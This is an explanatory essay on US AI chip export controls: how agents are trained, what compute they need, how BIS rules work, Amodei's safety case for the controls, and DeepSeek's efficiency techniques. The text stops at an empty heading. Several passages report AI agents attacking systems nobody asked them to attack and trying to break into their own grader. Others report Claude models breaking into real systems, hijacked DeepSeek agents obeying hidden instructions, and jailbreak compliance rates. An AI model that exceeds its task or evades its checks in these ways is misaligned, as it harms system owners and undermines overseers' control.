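# Chip export controls as a limit on which states can train agentic AI

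## What the chip controls cover and why training AI agents needs the chips

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export its most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips, and certain machinery for making advanced chips, to China. It has since extended the requirement to more countries, more of the machinery, the fast memory that AI chips need, and some data centres abroad that rent out their chips over a network. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these export controls. The chips do the arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. *Beyond Chips*, a review of the controls by the American Action Forum, a policy institute, points out that China has plenty of data, factories and trained people. Computing power, or compute, is one of the few things China's AI developers need that is scarce and that other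 countries can restrict.

In its October 2023 revision of the controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) justified them on military grounds, saying that advanced AI models could improve weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and high-tech surveillance. Another argument for the controls concerns agentic AI, meaning systems that pursue a goal over many steps, using tools and acting with little supervision. On this argument, the controls keep the most capable agents out of the hands of states that would build them with less care. Whether they can do so depends first on how much developers need the controlled chips to build an agent.

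### How developers train an agent

Most current agents are language models trained to take actions. To fix a bug in a large program, for example, an agent runs a command, reads the result and then runs another, sometimes hundreds of times.

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (such as a word or part of a word) in large amounts of text and other data. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the correct token more likely. Researchers measure the compute this takes in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. A common rule of thumb is C ≈ 6ND, where C is the pretraining compute, N is the number of parameters in use and D is the number of tokens. Developers usually enlarge the model and the data together, and doubling both quadruples the compute.

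A pretrained model can continue almost any text but has had no practice at finishing a job. According to *Environments as Scaffold* (2026), the usual next step is a warm-up of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate recorded examples of good work. For agents, these examples are long. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) presents Agents-A1, a 35-billion-parameter agent whose developers collected worked tasks averaging 45,000 tokens each, or roughly a hundred printed pages. Fine-tuning was the first of three stages in its training.

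The next step is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. *RollArt* (2025), which describes a system for doing this at scale, divides the process into a repeating cycle of three stages. In the "rollout" stage, the model works through a task, taking actions and receiving the environment's response to each. The reward stage scores the attempt. The training stage uses the score to update the model's parameters, and the next rollout starts from the updated model.

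*T1* (2026) describes one such cycle. T1 is an agent with 122 billion parameters that works by typing commands into a computer, and its developers used only reinforcement learning to turn a language model into an agent. Each practice task consists of an instruction, a copy of a computer environment with fixed resources, a reference solution and a checking program that the agent does not see. The agent may make 300 or more tool calls before it finishes. The checking program then runs a series of tests on what the agent has done, and the results determine the reward.

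Reinforcement learning uses compute in two ways. The developer runs the model to produce attempts at a task, which is called inference and is the same kind of work a chatbot does for its users. The developer also trains the model by changing its parameters. In a long task, the agent may take several hundred steps before the developer learns whether they were any good, so each result takes a lot of inference. The T1 developers ran inference and training at the same time on separate groups of chips, one generating attempts for the next round while the other trained on the current ones.

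### Why the work takes large clusters

Training and inference place different demands on a chip. During training, a model can process many tokens at once, so arithmetic speed usually limits how fast it runs. During inference, it generates one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory at each step, so memory speed matters more. *RollArt* therefore sends the arithmetic-heavy stages to chips with fast processors and the memory-heavy stages to chips with fast memory.

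Agents add a further difficulty because the record of a long task has to stay in memory while the agent works. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues that memory capacity can become the limit, leaving both the processor and the memory channels partly idle, and that the links between chips are the next bottleneck.

AI chips therefore carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast memory stacked beside the processor. Even so, large models do not fit on one chip. At two bytes per parameter, a model of T1's size takes up 244 gigabytes, while Nvidia's H200 chip holds 141. T1's training also ran a second model of the same size alongside the first for days, to estimate how well each attempt was going. Developers have to spread such models over many chips, which must exchange results continually, so slow links leave expensive processors idle.

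T1 is small compared with frontier-scale training runs, which use about as much compute as the largest of their time. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly an octillion calculations, or 10²⁷, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, against 18 quintillion for GPT-1 in 2018. *Model size scaling in 2023 2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a model it describes as "probably" Anthropic's Mythos 5. The LessWrong figure is an outsider's guess, but it is of the same order of magnitude as the one for GPT-6 Astra. An older summary by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI's use of compute, listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020 because developers have used more chips at once, trained for longer and bought better chips.

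Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave the number of chips behind GPT-6 Astra as 100,000, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. Some arithmetic shows why the number has to be so high. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, has become the unit in which analysts state amounts of compute ("H100-equivalents"). It performs at most about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If a cluster achieves 40 per cent of that peak, which is a fair assumption for a well-run one, then 10²⁷ operations take:

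- about eight years on 10,000 H100s
- nearly ten months on 100,000
- about twenty days on 1.5 million, the H100-equivalent capacity of the largest data centre that Epoch AI knows of

At the H100's launch price of $34,000, the chips alone cost $3.4 billion in the middle option. Many governments could afford that, but they would also need a seller willing to supply them.

Even at the frontier, the size of an agent's pretraining run is not enough on its own to judge the agent's ability. The publication Transformer reported in 2025 that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed that OpenAI had found its very large GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. Coding is central to what agents do.

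### Why anyone can restrict the supply

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) describes a supply chain that depends on a handful of companies. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei design the chips. By the end of 2025 these five had shipped roughly 20 million, and Nvidia's accounted for more than 66 per cent of the AI computing capacity in use. Most designers own no factories and send their designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mainly in Taiwan. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that the most advanced factories need to print the finest features onto silicon.

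Other chipmaking equipment comes from slightly more places. The American Action Forum cites industry figures that put the United States' share of the value added in such equipment at 41 per cent, and those of Europe and Japan at 24 per cent each. These allies can therefore close off most of the market if they act together. They have often not done so. According to the same review, American controls have historically been stricter than those of Europe and Asia, which lets foreign suppliers sell what American firms cannot.

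Shortages make the export controls more restrictive. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) finds that the main bottleneck in production moved from packaging (the joining of processor and memory, which TSMC also does) in late 2024 to memory in 2025. In the second half of 2025, the four big American chip designers took nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Buyers excluded by the controls cannot find spare supply elsewhere, because even buyers who face no legal obstacle have to wait.

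### How US law reaches chips made in Taiwan

An Nvidia chip can go from a Taiwanese factory to a Chinese customer without entering the United States, so an ordinary export control, which governs what leaves the country, would not cover it. BIS covers such chips through its foreign direct product rules, under which the United States claims jurisdiction over certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools. TSMC's factories contain American machines, and chip designers everywhere use American design software, so practically every advanced chip qualifies.

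The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that each foreign direct product rule applies only to a particular combination of item, destination, user and use. The October 2022 controls added two of these rules, one for advanced computing items and one for supercomputers bound for China. They also widened an existing rule aimed at companies on the Entity List, the US register of firms that need a special licence. A seller in Taiwan or Singapore therefore needs US permission before it ships a controlled chip to Shanghai.

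The same mechanism also limits Chinese chip designers. The controls restricted Huawei's access to TSMC, so it makes its Ascend chips through a separate manufacturing chain. Epoch AI estimates that Ascend chips made up roughly 6 per cent of the AI chips of 2025.

### Which chips count

BIS draws the line with a measure called total processing performance (TPP). To find it, one takes the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second and multiplies by the bit length of the numbers involved. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

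1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

The H100's score is more than three times the control threshold of 4,800. The chip runs about half as fast on 16-bit numbers as on 8-bit numbers, but the score multiplies speed by bit length, so it stays the same. A manufacturer therefore gains nothing by quoting the chip's speed in another number format. A second test, of performance relative to the chip's area, covers smaller chips that a buyer could otherwise combine in large numbers.

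The first version of the control, in October 2022, applied only to chips that combined high processing power with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, an H100 with slower links, and sold it legally in China until the October 2023 revision removed the condition on link speed.

Under that revision, BIS also adopted a presumption of denial for applications for licences to export to Macau or Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. For the other countries that it brought under the licence requirement, BIS presumed approval unless the buyer had its headquarters or ultimate parent company in Macau or a D:5 country. A Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country thus also faced a presumption of denial.

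TPP measures only arithmetic, so it is a better guide to a chip's usefulness for pretraining than for the later stages of training an agent. A chip could fall under the threshold and still have the large, fast memory needed to generate attempts. Epoch AI's index for comparing hardware on inference includes memory and communication between chips as well as raw speed. *Our latest work*, Epoch AI's running list of its findings, includes a November 2026 estimate that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while compute capacity grew only 2.6 times.

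BIS has revised the controls again and again, in both directions:

- **October 2022:** first broad controls on AI chips, and on equipment for making advanced chips, for China.
- **October 2023:** new performance thresholds, more countries, and a test of where the buyer has its headquarters.
- **December 2024:** controls on high-bandwidth memory and on more chipmaking equipment.
- **January 2025:** the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the next administration declined to enforce.
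- **January 2026:** case-by-case review, in place of presumed denial, for some chips bound for China, including the H200.
- **November 2026:** a licence requirement for chips in data centres that give companies from D:5 countries or Macau large-scale remote access.

The last of these also removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule from the regulations. It kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026).

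### Stopping, delaying and limiting

Chip controls might stop a state from training agents at all, delay when it reaches each level of ability, or limit how many agents it can train and run, whatever their quality. Debate about the controls tends to conflate these effects, and evidence for one can be useless for judging another. For instance, a strong Chinese model shows that the controls have not stopped China, but it doesn't show whether the model would have come a year sooner without them.

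Stopping a state from training agents is the most demanding aim, and for agents in general it looks out of reach. At two bytes per parameter, the 35 billion parameters of Agents-A1 occupy 70 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a single H200. Training needs several times as much memory, which a few servers can provide. A developer can also skip pretraining by starting from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Border controls cannot reliably keep out the few chips this takes. Stopping frontier-scale training looks more feasible. A state with 10,000 H100s would need eight years for a run of GPT-6 Astra's size, and by then the result would no longer be a frontier model.

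A gap in compute can be roughly converted into a delay in years. Suppose the compute used in the largest American training runs grows fivefold a year, and another state's largest runs always use one tenth as much. That state reaches any given run size log 10 ÷ log 5 ≈ 1.4 years after the Americans. At one hundredth, the delay is 2.9 years. If the state's compute stops growing, the delay increases by a year every year. These figures describe the size of training runs, not the ability of the models, and better training methods can narrow the gap in ability.

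Such a delay also takes time to appear. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, so chips bought before a ban stay useful for years afterward. The American Action Forum expects the controls only to delay the states they target. It cites the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, through which the United States and its allies restricted technology sales during the Cold War. Those restrictions slowed the targeted countries' progress but did not prevent them from acquiring the technology.

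Limits on quantity get less attention, though they may matter as much for agents. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs a month of the size that produced GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. A developer with that much compute can run many experiments, and fail many times, for each model it releases. A state with a tenth of the chips could put most of them into a single run and perhaps obtain a comparable agent, but it would have to give up other experiments to do so. Afterwards, it would have about a tenth of the capacity to run copies of the agent, including the copies that generate attempts for training the next one.

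## The safety argument for denying chips, and the case against it

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has argued publicly for stricter chip controls since January 2025. His reasons have changed since then, and he did not begin with safety. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so the policy would also hold back some of its rivals.

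### How Amodei's argument developed

Just after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong, cheap model, Amodei considered in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* whether the controls still made sense. He argued that falling costs do not reduce the demand for chips, because companies spend what they save on training better models. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to need millions of chips and to arrive, most likely, in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, both countries would have such systems, and China might put more of its talent and money into their military uses. If it could not, only the United States and its allies would have them, at least for a while. Amodei accepted that tens of thousands of chips would reach China despite the controls, but he wanted to stop it from buying millions. His argument is about military and political power,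 and the essay does not discuss the danger of AI that its own makers cannot control.

That danger came up in February 2025, when Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, asked him in an interview how someone who had warned about AI races could support the controls. Amodei replied that if two countries were evenly matched, neither could risk slowing down. With a two-year lead, the United States could perhaps spend six months making its own systems safe and still be ahead. A country can stay ahead by speeding up, which leaves less time for safety, or by holding its rival back, which is what export controls do. Amodei was tentative about the plan and admitted that it "may be futile".

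Anthropic continued to press for chip controls. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the company, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most important factor in China's progress that the United States could control. Anthropic later published two scenarios for 2028, one in which democracies have a commanding lead and one in which China is close behind, and argued that tighter compute controls would help bring about the first. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reported a further appeal in July 2026. By then the company was complaining that Chinese rivals were catching up through unauthorised distillation, which is training a model on another model's outputs.

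*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called for AI companies to slow down. Amodei wrote that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time well. His plan had three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and then coordination with authoritarian governments.

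Under Amodei's plan to slow AI development, companies in democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, according to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026). To lengthen that lead, he asked Washington to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to act against smuggling and remote access to data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He had been less worried about remote access in 2025, when he told ChinaTalk that a provider could cut off a rented chip at once. He forecast that the measures he asked for could widen the American lead "significantly over the next 3-5 years", as quoted in Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO's China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as 'Hostile' and 'Groundless'* (2026), a Russian state outlet's version of a Chinese newspaper report.

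At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. Amodei wanted the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping the export controls. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he also argued that America's advantage was already large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that he backed three bills to tighten the chip rules.

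Put together, the safety argument has four premises:

1. Some states, China above all, would build powerful agents with less care than American companies do.
2. A state that cannot buy advanced chips in very large numbers will fall behind.
3. A leader can delay its own work by up to the length of its lead and still be first.
4. The leader will spend that time on safety.

A state's chip supply limits how many training runs it can do and how large they can be, but a state could also steal a powerful agent. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* objected that China could steal the first such models almost immediately, then conceded that it would probably lack the chips to run them in competitive numbers. That concession supports only part of the safety argument, because even a few copies of a stolen agent could do harm in careless hands, and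 chip controls don't protect against that.

### How much time a lead buys

Suppose a Chinese developer will match today's best American model in nine months. If the Chinese developer keeps its pace, the American leader can stop development for nine months before its rival catches up. With a four-month lead, it can stop for four months. If the leader instead slows to a fraction *s* of its rival's pace, a lead of *L* months lasts *L* ÷ (1 − *s*) months, so working at half pace doubles the time.

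| Lead | Rival catches up if the leader stops | Rival catches up if the leader works at half pace | Time for safety at Amodei's 2025 ratio (a quarter of the lead) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 24 months | 48 months | 6 months |
| 9 months | 9 months | 18 months | about 2 months |
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 1 month |

Amodei's figure of two years was a generous illustration. In an essay a month earlier, he had judged DeepSeek's model to be close to American models seven to ten months older. At the ratio he gave ChinaTalk, a lead of that size allows about two months of safety work. His 2026 hope of "an extra year or two" needs a far longer lead. A leader that loses a year ends up three months behind if it started nine months ahead, and eight months behind if it started four months ahead.

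Chip controls could make up the difference in principle. If the largest American training runs keep growing fivefold a year, extending a nine-month lead to twelve months would require cutting China's largest runs by a third relative to the American ones, and extending a four-month lead to twelve would require cutting them by about two thirds. Both figures assume that a model's ability follows the size of its training run, which is only roughly true. Neither cut would take effect quickly while China still had the chips it bought earlier.

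The rival's pace may also change when the leader stops. Chinese developers would slow down if they rely on distilling American models, because a pause would leave them with nothing new to copy. But they would speed up if they recruited the leader's frustrated engineers or received emergency funding from their government. A rival that sped up by 50 percent would close a nine-month lead in six months.

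Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates the effect of Amodei's proposal to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. The group's modelling generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement. It finds that the rule would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. If the rule bound only American companies, the office-work delay would use up all or most of a four-month lead, and at least a third of a nine-month one. Lifland believes that very low risk requires many years of slowdown. He doesn't think the United States has a lead that long, so he wants an agreement with China.

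### Are Chinese companies less careful?

Amodei wrote in September that "CCP-associated projects" would run risks that American companies "are carefully preventing". "CCP-associated projects" covers both private companies and state programmes, although the kind of evidence differs between the two.

The best measurements of Chinese models come from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls. In September 2025 CAISI published tests of three DeepSeek models. It hid malicious instructions in material that agents would read during a task, and agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents built on American models. Some of the hijacked agents sent phishing emails or ran malware in the simulations. When the testers used a common trick for getting round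 a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

Those differences are large, and a company that cared more about misuse could have narrowed them. But they come from models more than a year old, and they concern misuse and hijacking by outsiders. CAISI did not test for Amodei's newer fear, which is of agents that go beyond their task without an outsider's involvement.

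Safety ratings of individual companies divide less neatly by country. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded eight developers on their safety practices. Anthropic and OpenAI received C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Two other American companies, xAI and Meta, received grades in the D range, as did three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. On this evidence, three American companies are more careful than the Chinese ones, but the rest of the American industry is not clearly so. The grades also depend heavily on what a company publishes, which puts firms that disclose little at a disadvantage.

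Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a set of safety commitments in December 2024. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks, including loss of control. These documents are weak evidence of what happens during training, as they would be in any country.

The American record of 2026 counts against this argument. In the OpenAI incident, which involved the AI company Hugging Face, the agents also tried to break into the program that was grading them. Amodei described them as behaving like a "fanatically devoted collective" and warned other companies against treating the episode as one firm's failure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) described four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security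 tests. Anthropic's staff had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and the models discounted signs that the systems were real. CNN and The Indian Express reported in August and September that Meta and Google had confirmed break-ins by their models too.

The public knows about many of these incidents because the companies investigated and admitted them, which is a form of care. The lack of comparable reports from China could mean that Chinese companies contain their agents better, that their agents are less capable, or that nobody has reported the failures. But two of the world's three best-rated developers lost control of agents within a few months, and the third, Google, had a break-in as well. American companies do not reliably prevent these accidents, though they may be trying harder than Chinese companies to do so.

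### What the two governments require

A government can require careless companies to take precautions, but it can also use AI carelessly even when the companies that built it were careful. In the United States, the binding rules come mainly from state governments. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with a 72-hour reporting deadline, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, Morrison Foerster reported in July. In November 2026 Amodei was still asking for a federal law that would let the government block a dangerous model's training or release.

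Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI to the public to pass a security assessment before release and to register their algorithms. Officials focus on content, including political content, so a model can pass without anyone testing whether its agents stay within their instructions. A national framework of September 2025 lists loss of control among the risks of AI, but it is not legally binding.

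Calling China the unregulated party is therefore wrong, because its government has more power than the American government to stop a release, though it uses that power mostly for purposes other than safety. In 2025 Amodei made a different argument against Beijing, calling DeepSeek's staff "smart, curious researchers" but objecting that they answered to an authoritarian government with a record of human rights violations and aggression abroad. That record is relevant to what China's leaders would do with a powerful agent, but it is poor evidence of how carefully the country's engineers would train one. In either country, rules for consumer products reveal little about the agents that armed forces and intelligence services might build.

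The claim about care is thus the weakest of the four premises, but Amodei's argument only partly depends on it. His point to ChinaTalk about evenly matched rivals holds even if both are equally careful, because each fears losing. But that version of the argument supports a lead for any responsible country, so the case for an American lead has to rest on political reasons.

### Whether the leader would slow down

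Chip controls restrict China but don't require American companies to spend any of their lead on safety, and the leading American companies compete with one another. A developer nine months ahead of China but six weeks ahead of its nearest American rival has only six weeks to spare, unless something slows that rival too. Amodei told ChinaTalk that American companies differ from Chinese ones because a single law can bind all the American companies. In September 2026 he acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need the government's support. The assumption that a leader will use its time well therefore depends on legislation that the United States has not passed.

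Most safety rules require very little lead in compute. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the rules under discussion would add 1 or 2 per cent to the cost of training, which would reduce a tenfold advantage in compute to about 9.8-fold. If compute grows fivefold a year, that is a loss of less than five days. A long lead matters for measures that delay work by months, which companies have the most reason to avoid.

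Anthropic has committed to giving outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, and to trying a 14-day waiting period before it uses new models in AI research. Lifland's group estimates that the waiting period, if Anthropic kept it up throughout, would delay the automation of AI research by about two weeks. A six-week delay to a single pretraining run, with other research continuing, would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days. These delays are a real disadvantage to a company in a race, but they are much shorter than the year or two that Amodei wants.

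Critics doubt that larger sacrifices will follow. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Mowshowitz argues that by racing, Anthropic induces others to race. Amodei conceded in November that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but replied that his company had many times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

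Amodei's earlier essay poses a harder problem for the safety argument. In January 2025 he suggested that the United States might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, because AI systems can help make better AI systems. A country that used its lead to accelerate in this way could not also use it to wait. By 2026 Amodei wanted limits on this process, but a government that adopted chip controls to secure a lasting lead would feel little need to slow down for safety.

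### Racing and cooperation

China's commerce ministry called the September essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI", Stan reports. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, saw a contradiction in asking for China's cooperation while trying to widen the lead over it. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University suggested a commercial motive, since Chinese open-weight models are competing with Anthropic's on cost and performance.

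Some of the distrust extends to engineers. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a widely read post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, who wrote that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race" and that he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. He was racing because other companies would go on without him, a reason that would apply with or without export controls. But he also feared that one American company would hold the best systems, an outcome the controls are meant to achieve.

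Bauschard takes the objection further. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it believed that American companies were close to a decisive system. The more successful the controls, the stronger that temptation becomes, because if American companies gain a lead long enough to pause comfortably, Beijing may think it has one last chance to act.

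Supporters of the controls reply that the race would exist anyway. Amodei told ChinaTalk that adversaries of this size would compete by default, and that only compelling evidence of danger to everyone would change that. He had also heard that an earlier American delegation on AI safety found little interest on the Chinese side. The policy institute IFP recommends extending the American lead to gain time and strengthen the American position in negotiations, in a list of 23 proposals that also appeared as Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. The list also recommends using talks with China to draw up joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI's abilities.

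Events in 2026 count against the strong claim that export controls rule out cooperation. With the controls in force, the US and Chinese governments planned an AI dialogue for September, and the Center for American Progress urged them to use it to discuss loss of control and the speed of development. The White House then announced steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. But a hotline is a much smaller step than a limit on training. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, quotes Anthropic's conditions for a meaningful pause, which include several leading developers in several countries stopping together, each able to verify that the others have stopped. If China regards the controls as an attempt to hold it back, it has less reason to admit inspectors. Nobody can observe how the talks would have gone without the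 controls, so how much the controls hinder cooperation is a matter of judgement.

The disagreement is partly about order. Lifland would have the United States pause first to show China that it is serious, then negotiate, and try to slow China down only if the talks failed. Amodei would keep the controls throughout, so China would negotiate from a weaker position, which gives it reason to want a deal but also to suspect the terms. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* argues that governance must extend beyond a single coalition of democracies, and calls for the United Nations to begin work on verification before the next major advance.

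### Whether there is a threshold to reach first

All of this arithmetic depends on there being a period when a few months matter enormously. In early 2025 Amodei expected that period to come in 2026 or 2027, and by 2030 at the latest. By September 2026 he was speaking of the next three to five years, which runs to 2031. Bauschard asks what the leader would be ahead in, and whether the lead would outlast the next model release. If AI's effects build up gradually and being first is never decisive, the leader can tolerate falling a few months behind for the sake of caution, and it doesn't need a special margin to do so.

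The controls also look worse over a longer period. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) warned that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to do more with less compute. Amodei granted in 2025 that China would probably catch up in making chips within 10 to 15 years, but called that timescale "almost irrelevant", which is true only if the decisive period comes before China catches up.

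The evidence for an early threshold has grown since then. Amodei reported that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer of 2026, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's could be capable of taking over the entire internet. But a leader can use each month of its lead only once. If it has a nine-month lead and stops for six months in 2027, and the dangerous systems turn out to be two years further off, it will have three months of lead left when they arrive, unless the controls have widened the gap again by then.

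## DeepSeek: strong models from fewer and weaker chips

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, released its V3 model in December 2024. R1, which reasons at length before it answers, followed in January 2025. Both are open-weight models. V3 did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on standard tests, and DeepSeek put the cost of training it at $5.576 million. Many commentators took this as proof that the chip controls had failed. Whether they were right depends partly on which chips DeepSeek used and how much its models and those of its Chinese rivals learned from American ones.

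### How V3 saved compute

An ordinary language model uses all its parameters to process every token. V3 is a "mixture of experts". Most of its layers contain 256 small sub-networks, the experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token. One additional expert processes every token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a total of 671 billion parameters, with 37 billion active for each token. In the rule C ≈ 6ND, N is the number of active parameters, so V3 needed about an eighteenth of the compute that a model using all 671 billion would need on the same data.

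The design fails if the router keeps sending tokens to the same few experts, because the chips that hold them are then overloaded while the others sit idle. Developers had usually prevented this by adding a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, which makes the model slightly worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable offset to its router score. After each training step, the system lowers the offset for any expert that received too many tokens and raises it for any that received too few.

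V3 also saves memory. When a model generates text, it refers back to every earlier token through stored lists of numbers called keys and values. These lists take up more space as the text gets longer, and in a long agent task they can fill a chip's memory. V3 compresses the keys and values for each token into one much shorter list, stores that, and reconstructs them when needed. This mostly helps with inference.

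DeepSeek also did most of V3's training arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles a chip's speed compared with 16-bit numbers. Eight bits cover only a narrow range of values. Developers normally scale a whole table of numbers to fit that range, but a single unusually large entry then makes all the others less precise. DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups, such as 128 at a time, so that an outlier affected only its own group. It kept the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25 per cent of the error in a 16-bit run.

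The remaining savings were a response to the chip itself. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), Nvidia had cut the H800's links to other chips in the same server from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second to comply with US rules. A mixture of experts depends heavily on communication, since each token has to travel to whichever chips hold its experts. Across servers, DeepSeek found, this traffic would take about as long as the computing. Its engineers made several changes:

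- They wrote a schedule in which a chip computes on one batch of data while it exchanges the results of another, which hides most of the delay.
- They let the router send each token to at most four servers.
- They set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage the traffic.
- They avoided splitting single calculations across chips during training, a common technique that works badly over slow links.

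Any developer could benefit from mixtures of experts, compressed memory and 8-bit training. Only the work on communication between chips was clearly a response to the export controls, and some of that work would also be useful on a cluster of unrestricted chips.

### What the run cost

DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s and priced the work at an assumed rental rate of $2 per chip-hour.

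| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives its pretraining compute as:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

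These figures are consistent with one another, though some sceptics suspected DeepSeek of understating its chip use. The compute spread over 2.664 million chip-hours comes to about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip, or 35 per cent of the H800's peak on 16-bit numbers, which a well-run cluster can achieve. By the same rule, Meta's Llama 3.1 of 2024, which uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. V3 generally did better on tests than Llama 3.1, with about a twelfth of the compute.

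The $5.576 million covers much less than the headlines suggested. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that it includes only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. The figure also leaves out salaries, and it prices the chips as if DeepSeek had rented them by the hour. Buying 2,048 chips at the H100's launch price would cost about $70 million. High-Flyer had also built a cluster of about 10,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips before the controls began, which DeepSeek could use for experiments. A government trying to reproduce V3 from scratch would therefore need far more than $6 million and 2,048 chips.

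### How R1 learned to reason

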